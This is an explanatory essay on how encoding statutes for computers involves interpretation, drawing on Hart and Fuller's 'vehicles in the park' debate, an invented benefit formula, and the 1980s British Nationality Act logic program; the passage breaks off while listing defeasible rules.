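# Open texture in law and the limits of encoding statutes for machines

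## What it means to encode a law

Encoding a law means writing a version of a legal rule that a computer can apply. The word "encoding" refers to both the writing and the resulting program. Whoever writes the program is the encoder, whether an official, a contractor, a researcher or an AI model. Governments have relied on such programs for decades. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron described American agencies whose software ended people's Medicaid and food stamp benefits, flagged parents believed to owe child support and removed voters from the rolls.

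Each public authority, service provider and software vendor usually translates the law into code for its own system, which duplicates work and produces inconsistent results, according to the *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). For example, *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies Italy's electoral law to data from the 2022 general election and attributes the differing outcomes to a text that each implementer has to interpret anew.

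One proposed remedy is Rules as Code, in which governments would publish an official machine-usable version of their rules, ideally drafted together with the text. The OECD (2020) envisioned businesses getting this version directly from government through a software interface, with less need to interpret and translate the rules themselves. An official version would save everyone trouble if encoding only copied the law into another notation, but if encoding involves deciding what the law means, whoever writes the official version makes that decision for everyone.

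### Who makes, applies and interprets a statute

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the US Congress or the New Zealand Parliament. Legislators write statutes in general terms that must cover people they mostly don't know and circumstances they can only partly foresee.

An agency, such as a tax authority or a welfare department, then applies the statute. American administrative law divides agency actions into two kinds, and Citron's argument depends on the difference. In rulemaking, an agency sets a policy that affects the rights of many people, and the public can typically read a draft and comment on it. In adjudication, the agency decides one person's case, and that person can expect notice and a chance to be heard.

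Courts have the last word on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated Chief Justice Marshall's statement that it is judges' job to "say what the law is". For the previous four decades, the *Chevron* framework had required American courts to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The decision ended that framework, and judges must now reach their own view of a federal statute's meaning, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations of Law* (2024).

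At best, an American agency's program therefore contains the agency's reading of the law, which a court can reject. But judges see only the disputes that somebody brings to them, so until a claimant sues, the program's reading determines her payment. The programmer has no separate role alongside the legislature, agency and court in deciding what the law means.

### Three ways a machine can meet the law

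The oldest way to encode a law is to write out its rules by hand. Researchers did this for the British Nationality Act in 1986, and experts still do it for tax and benefit rules. *Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language for this work and tries it on French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The encoding runs to about 1,500 lines, with the text of the law printed alongside the code, and it powers an online benefits simulator. OpenFisca, another system for encoding tax and benefit rules, already had a hand-written version in 365 lines of the general-purpose language Python. Competent people wrote both programs, but when the Catala team compared them, they gave different results for some families. Under article L755-12, the income cap on the benefit does not apply to single-child families in France's overseas territories,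 and the two programs handled that exception differently.

Hand-coding is slow, so researchers now ask language models to translate legal text into programs, which an ordinary computer then runs on the facts of a case. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) had models turn tax cases, and some of the statutory rules, into logic programs, which are sets of formal if-then rules. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well enough that the paper suggests later models might distil "entire legal systems" this way. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) applies the idea to regulatory compliance. One component generates code that separately determines whether a provision applies, whether the party complied, and what follows legally. A verifier checks the code in a loop, and an executor runs it on the evidence of a particular case.

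Language models that write legal code, like human encoders, need to know the current text of the law, because even an accurate translation of a superseded paragraph is wrong. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites work in which language models merged amendments into German statutes and got the text exactly right in only half of single steps.

In the newest approach, a language model reads the statute itself when it has to act, much as an official would, and nobody translates the statute into code first. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) build a policy proposal on this ability in *Law-Following AI*. They want the law to require AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, to refuse illegal orders and to refuse illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They write that earlier scholars mostly imagined engineers hard-coding a small, fixed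 set of formal rules before a machine went into service, because those scholars assumed that computers could not handle ordinary legal language. O'Keefe and colleagues think progress in AI has undermined that assumption. They write that leading models already reason about legal texts "with some reliability", can search for the relevant statutes and cases, and could in future consult a lawyer when a case is hard.

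These methods differ in where the interpretation takes place. In a hand-coded system, a person interprets the statute while writing the code, and others can inspect that code if the owner publishes it. Code written by a model is just as open to inspection, although perhaps nobody consciously chose the interpretation it contains. When a model reads the statute directly, there is no encoding to inspect beforehand, because the model interprets the text anew in each case. Whoever trained the model or wrote its instructions influences that interpretation indirectly.

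### A benefit that depends on a week's earnings

Suppose a legislature enacts a rule that pays a claimant $100 a week, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 that week. The rule looks easy to program. For earnings E above $200, the payment is 100 − 0.5 × (E − 200), which falls to zero when E reaches $400.

Suppose a claimant earns $800 in week one and nothing in week two. Counting earnings week by week eliminates the first payment and leaves the second unchanged. Averaging them over the fortnight gives $400 a week, which is just enough to eliminate both payments.

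| How the program treats earnings | Week one | Week two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week by week | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Averaged over the fortnight | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Week by week, with no floor at zero | −$200 | $100 | −$100 |

The last row shows how much human readers add to a rule without noticing. The rule sets no minimum payment. Every clerk would assume that the minimum is zero, but a program that applied the formula as written would calculate that the claimant owed money.

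The words "in that week" seem to settle the choice between the other two rows. If she did all the work in week one, averaging is a misreading. But suppose her employer reports wages once a fortnight, as a single figure of $800. The program cannot recover the weekly amounts from that figure, so the programmer must have it halve the figure, ask the claimant for her payslips, or hold the payment until someone has checked. Halving costs her $100, though it looks like a harmless conversion of units. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which unlawfully demanded repayment of welfare money, relied on averaging of this sort. Averaging can also pay a claimant too much. Someone who earns $300 one week and $100 the next should receive $50 and then $100, but averaging would pay her $100 both weeks.

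A small change in the facts makes the law itself uncertain. Say the $800 arrives on the Friday of week one, when she has done half the job and will finish the rest in week two. If people earn money when they are paid, she receives $100 for the fortnight. If they earn it when they do the work, she earned $400 in each week and receives nothing. A lawyer could argue either side. A clerk can wait until the question comes up, but the program must contain one answer, or an instruction to refer such cases to a person, before it can process her claim.

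Other choices follow quickly:

- **Rounding.** A claimant earns $250.60. If "each dollar" means each whole dollar, she receives $75.00. If part-dollars count in proportion, she receives $74.70.
- **Missing data.** No wage report arrives for week two. The program could assume zero earnings and pay $100, repeat the last known figure and pay nothing, or suspend the claim.
- **Shared custody.** The legislature adds $20 for any child "living with" the claimant, and a child spends half the year with each parent. A year has 365 nights, so one parent has at least 183 of them. Code that compares nights gives that parent the whole supplement, and code that asks only whether the child lives there pays it twice.

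These choices are ordinary, and *Rules, Computation and Politics*, which rebuilt the calculation of French housing benefit, found that real developers make such choices without comment. A longer statute or a better form could remove the need for most of them. Open texture, by contrast, is the feature of general terms that leaves unsettled whether they apply to some unforeseen cases. The word "earned" has open texture, for example. The drafters of an old benefit rule knew about wages but may never have thought about the gifts that viewers send to a person who streams video games.

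### The claim that encoding is interpretation, and the main reply

The thesis under test is that turning a statute into a form machines can follow is itself interpretation, so whoever writes the encoding holds power over what the machine does. In the classic statement of this thesis, Citron wrote that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they put them into code, even when they don't intend to make policy. The altered rule then governs large numbers of people, which makes it rulemaking in effect, but it skips the public comment that rulemaking normally requires. The programmers also lack the authority that legislatures delegate to agencies and the expertise that justifies the delegation. A contributor to the Law School Policy Review's *Blog Symposium on "Rules as Code"* (2025) still considered it a problem that coders interpret legislation without constitutional authority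 or accountability, and suggested that they might do so less if legislation were written with coding in mind.

The main reply is that human officials interpret too. *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, by an advocate writing as gauntlet173, argues that laws have no meaning apart from the readings people give them, so an encoder can only encode a reading, just as a lawyer can only offer one. Officials who cannot tell what a provision means ask around, then ask for legal advice, and if the advice is "it depends", they find someone to take responsibility for a policy. Sometimes they miss the ambiguity, and different offices apply the same words differently. An encoding only has to do as well as they do. It may well do better, because code is easier to test. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions produces 1,024 combinations of facts, which a computer can run in moments but no lawyer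 will work through.

Anyone who makes this reply accepts the first part of the thesis in order to resist the second. The reply is persuasive up to a point, because every benefits office also applies a reading of the law, and anyone who objects to encodings on that ground would have to object to those offices too. But some readings are better than others, and it matters who chose them. For example, halving a fortnightly wage figure is a poor reading of "in that week" whether a clerk or a program does it.

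A misreading written into code affects every claimant rather than just those on one clerk's desk, and it is harder for a claimant to challenge. Citron adds that people often cannot see the coded rule, that some systems keep no record of how they reached a result, and that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. But she also reports supporters' argument that software applies a rule the same way in every case. A uniform mistake, once found, needs only one correction, while a hundred inconsistent clerks would need retraining.

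gauntlet173 argues that "whoever does it now" should choose the reading. That is sensible when the programmer notices the choice and takes it to the official responsible. It offers less protection when the choice looks like a conversion of units, because the programmer may not notice it.

A natural safeguard is to keep the written statute supreme. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) summarises a report by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, who warn that enacting code as legislation would weaken the courts and give the executive too much power. They support computational models of the law, provided they stay subordinate to the text. The OECD's 2026 consultation takes the same position and goes further, stating that an official encoding "neither changes the law nor affects its interpretation". That can be true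 of the encoding's legal status, but it is harder to accept as a description of its effects. The claimant who lost $100 to an average keeps her right under the statute, but she will get the money only if she learns how the program treated her wages and contests it.

Evidence could weaken the thesis. If trained people who encoded the same statute separately consistently produced programs that gave the same answers, the interpretation involved would be too slight to worry about. If agencies and courts caught bad readings early and cheaply, encoders would still have power, but it would be well contained. And if drafters had to write the code alongside the text, they might find the doubtful words before the legislature voted on them. Anyone who tried to program the invented benefit would soon ask what "earned" means, and one more sentence in the statute would answer the question for wages. Legal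 philosophers debated whether drafters could ever answer every such question in advance long before governments began to publish code.

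## Why rules do not settle all their own applications

In a 1957 lecture at Harvard on the relation between law and morality, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer calls this the "most famous hypothetical in the common law world" in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, published a reply alongside the lecture, and lawyers still argue about who was right. Hart and Fuller disagreed about how much the words of a rule can decide, which matters for encoding because a program has little else to work from.

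### Hart's core and penumbra

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, considers a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but Hart asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. A general word such as "vehicle" must have some undisputed standard instances, or people could not use it to communicate. Hart called these the core. He called the cases that share some features with an ordinary car but lack others the penumbra. The features of roller skates do not settle whether they count as vehicles, so somebody has to decide and take responsibility for the consequences.

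Hart was answering the legal realists, American scholars of the 1930s who doubted that rules explain what judges do. He thought they had paid too much attention to the penumbra, but he agreed that judges cannot settle penumbral cases by deduction. From "no vehicles" and "roller skates are vehicles", anyone can deduce that the park keeper must turn skaters away, but deduction does not supply the premise that roller skates are vehicles. "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars," Hart wrote, and he thought classification was the heart of a judge's decision. Computers are very good at deduction, but the difficulty in penumbral cases is classification.

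An encoder has to find the missing premise somewhere, and the obvious move is to define the word. Hart described a judge who does this badly. The judge thinks of a standard car, picks out three of its features, and treats anything that has all three as a vehicle in every context. That test is easy to program:

| Object | Normally used on land | Can carry a person | Can propel itself | Program's answer |
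|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Electric toy car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Bicycle | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Aeroplane | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The program returns an answer for every object and never marks a case as doubtful. Hart objected that the judge had reached these answers without considering what the rule was for. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the aeroplane example from a 1931 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines covered an aeroplane.

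A longer definition of "vehicle" could exempt a toy car from a ban on vehicles in a park, but no definition could cover every case. Hart explained why in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Legislators are ignorant of fact, meaning they cannot know every combination of circumstances that the future will bring. If the world had a finite number of features, and we knew all the ways they could combine, we could write a rule for each possibility. A computer can check every combination of a rule's conditions, but only after someone has decided which conditions matter.

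Legislators also have unsettled aims. Those who banned vehicles from the park decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding cars, but they never weighed it against children's pleasure in electric toy cars, because they had not thought of the toys. If asked what they had meant, they would have to decide on the spot, and their answer would make the rule's aim more definite than it had been. An encoder who fixes the definition of "vehicle" in advance makes that decision for them before anyone knows what is at stake, which Hart called settling issues "in the dark".

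Hart still thought that law consists mostly of officials and private people following definite rules without making a fresh judgment each time. Schauer gives the example of a family in a pickup truck, loaded for a picnic, who see the "no vehicles" sign at the park gate and turn around, so their case never reaches a court.

How much a legislature can settle in advance also depends on the subject. Hart thought a plain rule against killing works because few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and those few, such as self-defence, are easy to list. A rule about which side of the road to drive on works because almost any choice would do as long as everybody knows it. But a legislature that wants industries to charge a "fair rate" can't say much beforehand about what is fair, so it hands the question to an agency. A legislature that wants people to take reasonable care leaves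 them to judge for themselves, and a court corrects them afterwards.

This is fairly encouraging for an encoder, because the core of a rule can go into code, and statutes full of rates, dates and thresholds should have a large core. Encoding the penumbra requires someone to make a choice that the legislature left open.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

Hart borrowed the term "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who also worked at Oxford. Waismann first presented the idea in his paper "Verifiability", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Schauer complains that a generation of law professors has since used the term as a synonym for vagueness, and that Hart encouraged them with the phrase "vagueness or 'open texture'". People who encode statutes have a practical reason to distinguish open texture, vagueness and ambiguity, because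 a drafter can fix some of these problems but not others.

A word is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings. If a statute requires claimants to report their earnings biweekly, they might have to report twice a week or once every two weeks. Each meaning is precise, and the drafter can remove the ambiguity by picking one. An encoder who notices the ambiguity knows to ask which meaning applies.

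A word is vague if it has borderline cases. The *Vagueness* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man 180 cm tall, whom some people would call tall and others would not. Schauer mentions a rule that drivers must have their lights on after dark, which is uncertain at dusk. The drafter can anticipate this uncertainty and require lights from 30 minutes after sunset instead, which is an arbitrary line but one that a driver or a program can follow.

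Some legal terms are vague in nearly all their applications. Montana required drivers only to keep their speed "reasonable" and "prudent" until the state's Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1998. Family courts decide custody in the "best interests" of the child. Schauer doubts that such phrases, considered only as language, have any clear instances, though Hart thought that even a "fair rate" has clear cases at the extremes. Anyone who replaced "best interests" with a formula when encoding the law would be making custody policy.

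Open texture is different because it affects words whose use has never been in doubt. Shapiro and Roberts, in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote Waismann's example of a cat that grows to a gigantic size. Everybody knew what a cat was before, but now nobody is sure whether to call this creature one. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had a similar example of a bird that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Waismann explains, in a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, that we can never foresee all the conditions in which we will use a term, so some possibility of doubt always remains, "however faint".

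Open texture is thus the constant possibility that a clear word will become vague. A drafter can fix a particular case of vagueness by drawing a line, as with the headlights. She cannot remove open texture that way, because the words she uses to draw the line could also become vague in cases she did not foresee. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had seen. It objects to treating open texture as possible vagueness and to Waismann's apparent assumption that only definitions draw boundaries, but neither objection would help a drafter foresee such cases.

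An encoder who knows that dusk is a doubtful case can write an instruction to refer it to an official, but she cannot write one for an exploding goldfinch, because she does not know there is anything to test for. The program will classify the bird by the features she listed without flagging it, whereas a clerk would at least notice something strange.

### Fuller's truck and the sleeping passenger

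In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Fuller attacked Hart's account of easy cases, the part of the theory that seemed safe. He argued that these cases are easy only because we already know roughly what the rule is for. The ban on vehicles might protect quiet, or it might protect people out for a stroll. Either purpose would keep out a noisy car, so nobody stops to ask which one it was. Fuller then supposed that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it would be an eyesore and invoke the ban. The three-feature program would exclude the truck, since it belongs on land, carries people and propels itself. Fuller asked whether the truck fell in the core or the penumbra.

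Fuller's other example, a statute that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station, works better. The police arrest a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. They also arrest a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. A program that tested for sleep would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket, and Fuller plainly thought that a sensible judge might do the opposite. He suggested that "sleep" in this statute could mean something like spreading oneself out on a bench or floor to spend the night.

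An encoder could program Fuller's version instead, but that would be a different rule, based on her own view of the statute's purpose. It would also fine a family who lay down on the station floor because a blizzard had stopped the trains. She could add an exception for blizzards, but there would still be cases she had not foreseen.

Fuller's view poses a bigger problem for the encoder than Hart's does. If purpose decides even easy cases, a program that handles ordinary cars correctly may do so only because nobody has yet met a car that threatens one purpose of the rule but not another. In 1958, quiet and safety were both reasons to keep cars out of the park. A nearly silent electric car does little harm to the park's peace but can still run somebody over. To handle that car correctly, the encoder has to know which purpose counts, and the words "no vehicles" don't specify that.

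Still, Fuller's examples show only that purpose sometimes overrides plain words, which does not establish his broader claim that nobody can apply plain words without considering purpose. It is hard to see how considering the purpose of a $200 earnings threshold could change it to $210.

### Schauer's defence of literal meaning

Schauer argues that the truck is troubling only because it is a vehicle. Had the veterans wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought to invoke the rule. So the words must include some things and exclude others before anyone asks about purpose. He concedes that a truck on a pedestal may not be a perfect example of a vehicle, so he prefers the example of the sleeping passenger, who was clearly asleep. In his view, meaning depends on the conventions of a community of speakers, which change slowly. If it depended on each occasion of use, we could not understand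 sentences we had never heard before. Schauer, an American lawyer, says he can follow much of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency at first reading, although he knows nothing about the subject.

The meaning of a word in a statute may depend on how lawyers use it. "Contract", "complaint" and "trespass" have legal meanings that differ from their everyday ones. A programmer who reads such a word in its everyday sense will get even the core cases wrong and have no reason to suspect a mistake, because the sentence seems clear. So a programmer who wants to follow the literal text still needs to know which words are technical terms.

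Schauer also argues that a legal system may reasonably accept some bad results. If judges, bureaucrats and police officers could rewrite a rule whenever they thought its words produced the wrong outcome, they would sometimes be mistaken, and the system may refuse them that power. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the US Supreme Court considered a statute that required people to file a document "prior to December 31". The losing side argued that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st, but the Court enforced the words. In code, the two readings differ by a single equals sign, and an encoder who added it would have misstated the law.

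But in *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the same Court held that a statute against obstructing the mail did not apply to a law officer who had arrested a mail carrier. A literal encoding of that statute would also have misstated the law, so no general policy about literal meaning works for both cases.

Schauer thinks the argument between Hart and Fuller is partly about facts, because in 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could define the core of its rules by their purpose or by what the legislators intended, instead of by their language. That left Hart claiming that purpose may control what a rule requires in some legal systems, while Fuller had said that it must in all of them. Schauer judges that Fuller's picture fits American courts fairly well, though many American decisions follow the text, and English courts are more formal. So a program that applies a statute literally might be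 faithful to the law in one country and unfaithful in another whose statute uses identical words.

### Dworkin and the murdering heir

In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit under the will of his grandfather, whom he had killed. Judges on both sides agreed that the state's statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

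On Hart's account, judges who go beyond the settled meaning of a rule exercise discretion and make a little new law. Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who succeeded Hart in his Oxford chair, disagreed. He argued that the law contains principles as well as rules, including the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. In his view, a judge in a hard case should look for the answer that best fits past legal decisions and best justifies them morally. He held that the parties have a right to that answer, even when competent lawyers disagree about it and nobody can prove it. Dworkin imagined a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, to show how a judge would find it.

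Hart had considered a similar idea in 1958, that the answer to a penumbral question is already "latent" in the rule and judges only draw it out. He preferred to say that laws are "incurably incomplete". He later wrote that it would be a mistake to look for one uniquely correct "fair rate" rather than a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. It's hard to see what evidence could decide between him and Dworkin, since a judge who believes she is discovering the answer may write much the same opinion as one who believes she is choosing it.

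The disagreement changes what counts as an encoder's mistake. For Hart, an encoder's choice in the penumbra can be unreasonable or beyond her authority, but there was no settled law for her to get wrong. For Dworkin, she can simply be wrong, and a claimant can get less than the law entitles him to. Neither philosopher offers her a way to calculate the answer from the statute. Nothing in New York's law of wills mentioned heirs who kill. Programmers can write rules with exceptions, but somebody has to think of the exception and decide that it outweighs the words. Schauer reports numerous decisions that allowed people who were in some way responsible for a death to inherit, so a blanket exception for guilty heirs would have gone too far.

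### Rules for reading rules

Hart thought that lawyers' general guides to interpretation could reduce uncertainty about how a rule applies but not remove it. The guides are themselves general rules in general words, so they need interpreting too, as would any further guides for interpreting them.

Wittgenstein raised a deeper version of this worry. He imagined a teacher who trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. The pupil could also take any further explanation in an unexpected sense. If that is right, no rule fixes its own application, not even "add two", and the problem extends to cases that Hart placed in a rule's clear core.

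A computer that keeps adding two does not escape this problem. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that machines break down, and that we can call an output a malfunction only if we know what the designer intended the machine to do. The same goes for a benefit program. The code determines what the agency will pay, but whether the payment is correct depends on something outside the code.

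Wittgenstein's worry applies to clerks, judges and chess players as much as to machines, and these people mostly manage to follow rules anyway, so it is not an objection to encoding in particular. According to Hart, some cases are plain because people generally agree, without discussion, on whether a rule's wording applies. The core of a statute therefore depends partly on its readers, and researchers have begun to test how far people agree when they read the same rule.

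Someone who takes these doubts further may conclude that the law is whatever the last interpreter says it is. Hart quotes Bishop Hoadly, who held that the true lawgiver is whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws. This is close to the claim that encoders hold power over what machines do, and Hart's answer to Hoadly also applies to encoders. He compared courts to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's rulings are final, but he can still get the score wrong, because he is supposed to apply a scoring rule with a settled core. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

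Like a scorer's ruling, a benefit payment that nobody appeals is final and can still be wrong. But Hart added that a game can survive only so many bad rulings. If the scorer often ignores the rule and the players accept it, they are playing a different game, scorer's discretion. A benefit scheme could change in the same way if claimants, officials and appeal tribunals all came to treat the program's output as the definition of what people are owed. The encoder would then be the true lawgiver, as Hoadly said of anyone with absolute authority to interpret the law.

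### How large is the penumbra?

None of these arguments can establish how much of a particular statute is in doubt. Hart and Fuller made up their one-sentence rules and chose the awkward objects to test them. Litigated cases are also a poor guide, because people seldom go to court when the outcome is obvious. The realist Karl Llewellyn, whom Schauer quotes, said that litigated cases bear the same relation to the underlying mass of disputes as homicidal mania does to normal life. A lawyer who learned about statutes only from law reports would think they were nearly all penumbra, while a programmer who tested her code only on routine claims could easily underestimate how many cases are doubtful.

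How common doubtful cases are depends on whether one counts phrases or people. In the invented benefit that pays less as weekly earnings rise, the words "living with" matter only to parents who share custody, but "in that week" matters to every earner whose employer reports wages by the fortnight. One doubtful phrase can therefore affect more people than a dozen in provisions that hardly anyone uses. A small proportion of claims may also involve many people. If an agency decides a million claims a year and 99 percent of them fall squarely in the core, somebody still has to choose how the rule applies to the other 10,000.

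Schauer adds that the boundary between core and penumbra is itself blurred, so two careful readers could count different numbers of unclear cases. The most direct way to get even a rough count is to try to state every condition in a whole statute formally and note each place where the wording does not settle whether the condition is met. In the 1980s, researchers tried to state the British Nationality Act formally.

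## Statutes written as logic programs

Those researchers were following up the American legal scholar Layman Allen's 1957 proposal that drafters use symbolic logic. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes how Allen broke a statute into its elementary statements, a "systematically pulverized form", and then asked how those statements connected. Small words caused much of the difficulty in working out the connections.

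The sentence "the agency shall pay the claimant unless she has moved abroad" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the agency must pay claimants who haven't moved abroad, in which case another section could still provide for those who have, or it may also forbid the agency to pay those who have. Allen found this ambiguity in an American patent statute. He also analyzed section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, which sets out when a seller may rescind a sale, and counted eight possible readings (2 × 2 × 2), because each of its three conditions could run in one direction or both. Courts tended to adopt only one of the eight, because other sections of the Act supported it.

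Code that pays claimants who meet a condition and does nothing for the rest implements an "if and only if" reading of the statute, whether or not the programmer noticed that the condition could also be read as a plain "if".

Ma and Wilson object that Allen set aside the uncertainty in the words themselves. Drafters usually make "unless" ambiguous by accident, but they often choose a word like "reasonable" because it is vague.

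### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In July and August 1983 a student named Fariba Sadri translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. Her version covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages and came to roughly 500 rules. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that their group at Imperial College London chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained. It had also come into force only in January 1983, so there was no case law on it yet.

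They used Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program is a list of rules, each with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a British citizen if either parent is, at the time, a British citizen or settled there. In simplified form, the rule looks like this:

```
X becomes a British citizen on date D under section 1(1)
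    if X's birthplace is in the UK
    and D is X's date of birth
    and D is 1 January 1983 or later
    and a parent of X qualifies on D
```

The letters stand for any person and any date. Two more rules define a qualifying parent, one for citizens and one for settled people.

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To decide whether a boy named Peter is a citizen, the program finds a rule that would make him one and tries to establish each condition from another rule, a stored fact, a calculation or a question to the user. In the published example, Peter's claim depends on his father William, so the program prompts the user to say whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 on the last day of 1982. The user has to do a good part of the legal work to answer that. The user can type "why" in response to a question, or "how" after an answer, to see the rules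 behind it.

Section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981 does not specify when citizenship begins. The program needed a date, so the team assumed the date of birth. They thought the Act suggested the date of birth for abandoned babies too, but used the date of discovery as an approximation because nobody could be expected to know exactly when such a baby was born.

Programmers encoding the British Nationality Act 1981 had to rewrite earlier rules when they reached later sections. Under section 50 a man counted as the father of only his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child could become legitimate when the parents married. Parenthood therefore had to become a relation that could begin on a particular date, and the programmers had to change every rule that mentioned parents.

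The Act also refers to people who would have become citizens "but for" having died. In principle, applying that phrase could involve speculating about the life the person would have led. The team decided that the drafters only wanted a short way to refer to conditions listed elsewhere, and wrote a second set of rules for the dead. They remarked that the hard part was discovering what the drafters had intended.

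On the whole, though, the encoders found less ambiguity than they had expected, and they could usually identify the intended reading easily. This is evidence that encoding is not all guesswork, although they worked without a lawyer who could have disputed their readings.

"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" leaves openly vague terms such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined, as the Act does. The program assumes that these conditions are met and attaches them to its answer, so the user learns that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The Act also lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years, and the program covers this with a second rule that applies only if he decides to do so. This leaves each decision to the responsible official, but a conditional answer would be less help to a benefits office that has to pay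 or refuse a claim today.

### Babies whose parents nobody knows

Section 1(2) treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog's usual way of handling "not" gets this provision backwards.

Prolog uses negation as failure, which means it accepts "not Q" when every attempt to prove Q has failed. This relies on the closed-world assumption, that anything the program can't prove is false. The assumption is sensible for a railway timetable, since a train that isn't listed probably doesn't run, but much less sensible for facts about a baby's parents, which may be true even if the program has no record of them.

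Section 1(2) grants citizenship if nobody can show that the child was *not* born to a qualifying parent. If the program handles both negatives by failure, treating whatever it cannot prove as false, it refuses citizenship to a child whose parents are unknown, because it finds no qualifying parent and concludes that the child has none. The team avoided this by requiring the program to identify both the father and the mother, and show that neither qualified, before concluding that the child was not born to a qualifying parent.

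| What is known about the parents | Both negatives by failure | The team's version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| Mother does not qualify, father unknown | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| Neither parent qualifies | Not a citizen | Not a citizen |
| Mother qualifies | Citizen | Citizen |

Even in this version, the user has to tell the program whether an identified parent was neither a citizen nor settled, because the Act offers so many routes to citizenship that the team could not spell out every way a person could lack it.

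A lawyer would say the two columns differ in who bears the burden of proof. Negation as failure puts that burden on whoever needs the missing fact, and an encoder who accepts the default has allocated it without meaning to. Robert Kowalski, who worked on the nationality program, describes the defect more generally in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. He notes that negation as failure turns every "if" into "if and only if", whether or not the drafters intended it. This is Allen's ambiguity, settled here by the programming language. Kowalski suggested that encoders should have to declare when a list of conditions is complete. The Act contains one such declaration, section 37(4), which rules out any route to Commonwealth citizenship other than those in the Act.

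Under the foundling rule, the program also has to withdraw its conclusion that a child is a citizen if both parents turn up later and neither qualified. The Act made no provision for this, and Sergot and colleagues thought the drafters had not anticipated it. A lawyer would want to know whether the child had stopped being a citizen or had never been one.

### Exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions

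Drafters often state a general rule and list the exceptions afterwards. Classical logic is poorly suited to this because adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. An exception written as a separate if-then rule therefore contradicts the general rule instead of cancelling it.

Kowalski's example is section 40 of the British Nationality Act 1981, in which two subsections allow the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship in certain situations. Another subsection forbids this unless he is satisfied that letting them remain citizens would not be conducive to the public good. If these provisions were encoded separately, a program could derive both that he may act and that he may not. A human reader understands from the words "subject to the provisions of this section" that the prohibition takes priority. Kowalski encoded that priority by adding the public-good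 condition to both rules that grant the power.

He also showed how a logically equivalent version could go wrong. In ordinary logic, "he does not deprive anyone unless he is satisfied" is the same as "if he deprives someone, he is satisfied". In a program, the second version would let a user infer from the deprivation itself that the legal condition had been met, so it would place no limit on the Secretary of State.

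Copying an exception into other rules is laborious when the exception concerns a phrase used throughout a statute. Under section 50(5), time spent in the country in breach of the immigration laws does not count as ordinary residence. The Act never fully defines ordinary residence, so the encoder has no single rule to amend and must find every rule that uses the phrase. If she misses one, the program will count unlawful residence under that rule without any sign of error.

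Defeasible logic keeps the rules separate and ranks them instead. The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Suppose the invented weekly benefit had two provisions: a claimant shall receive the payment, and a full-time student shall not receive it unless she has a dependent child. An encoder could write three rules:

- **Payment rule:** claimants receive the money.
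- **Student rule:** full-time students do not. This defeats the payment rule.
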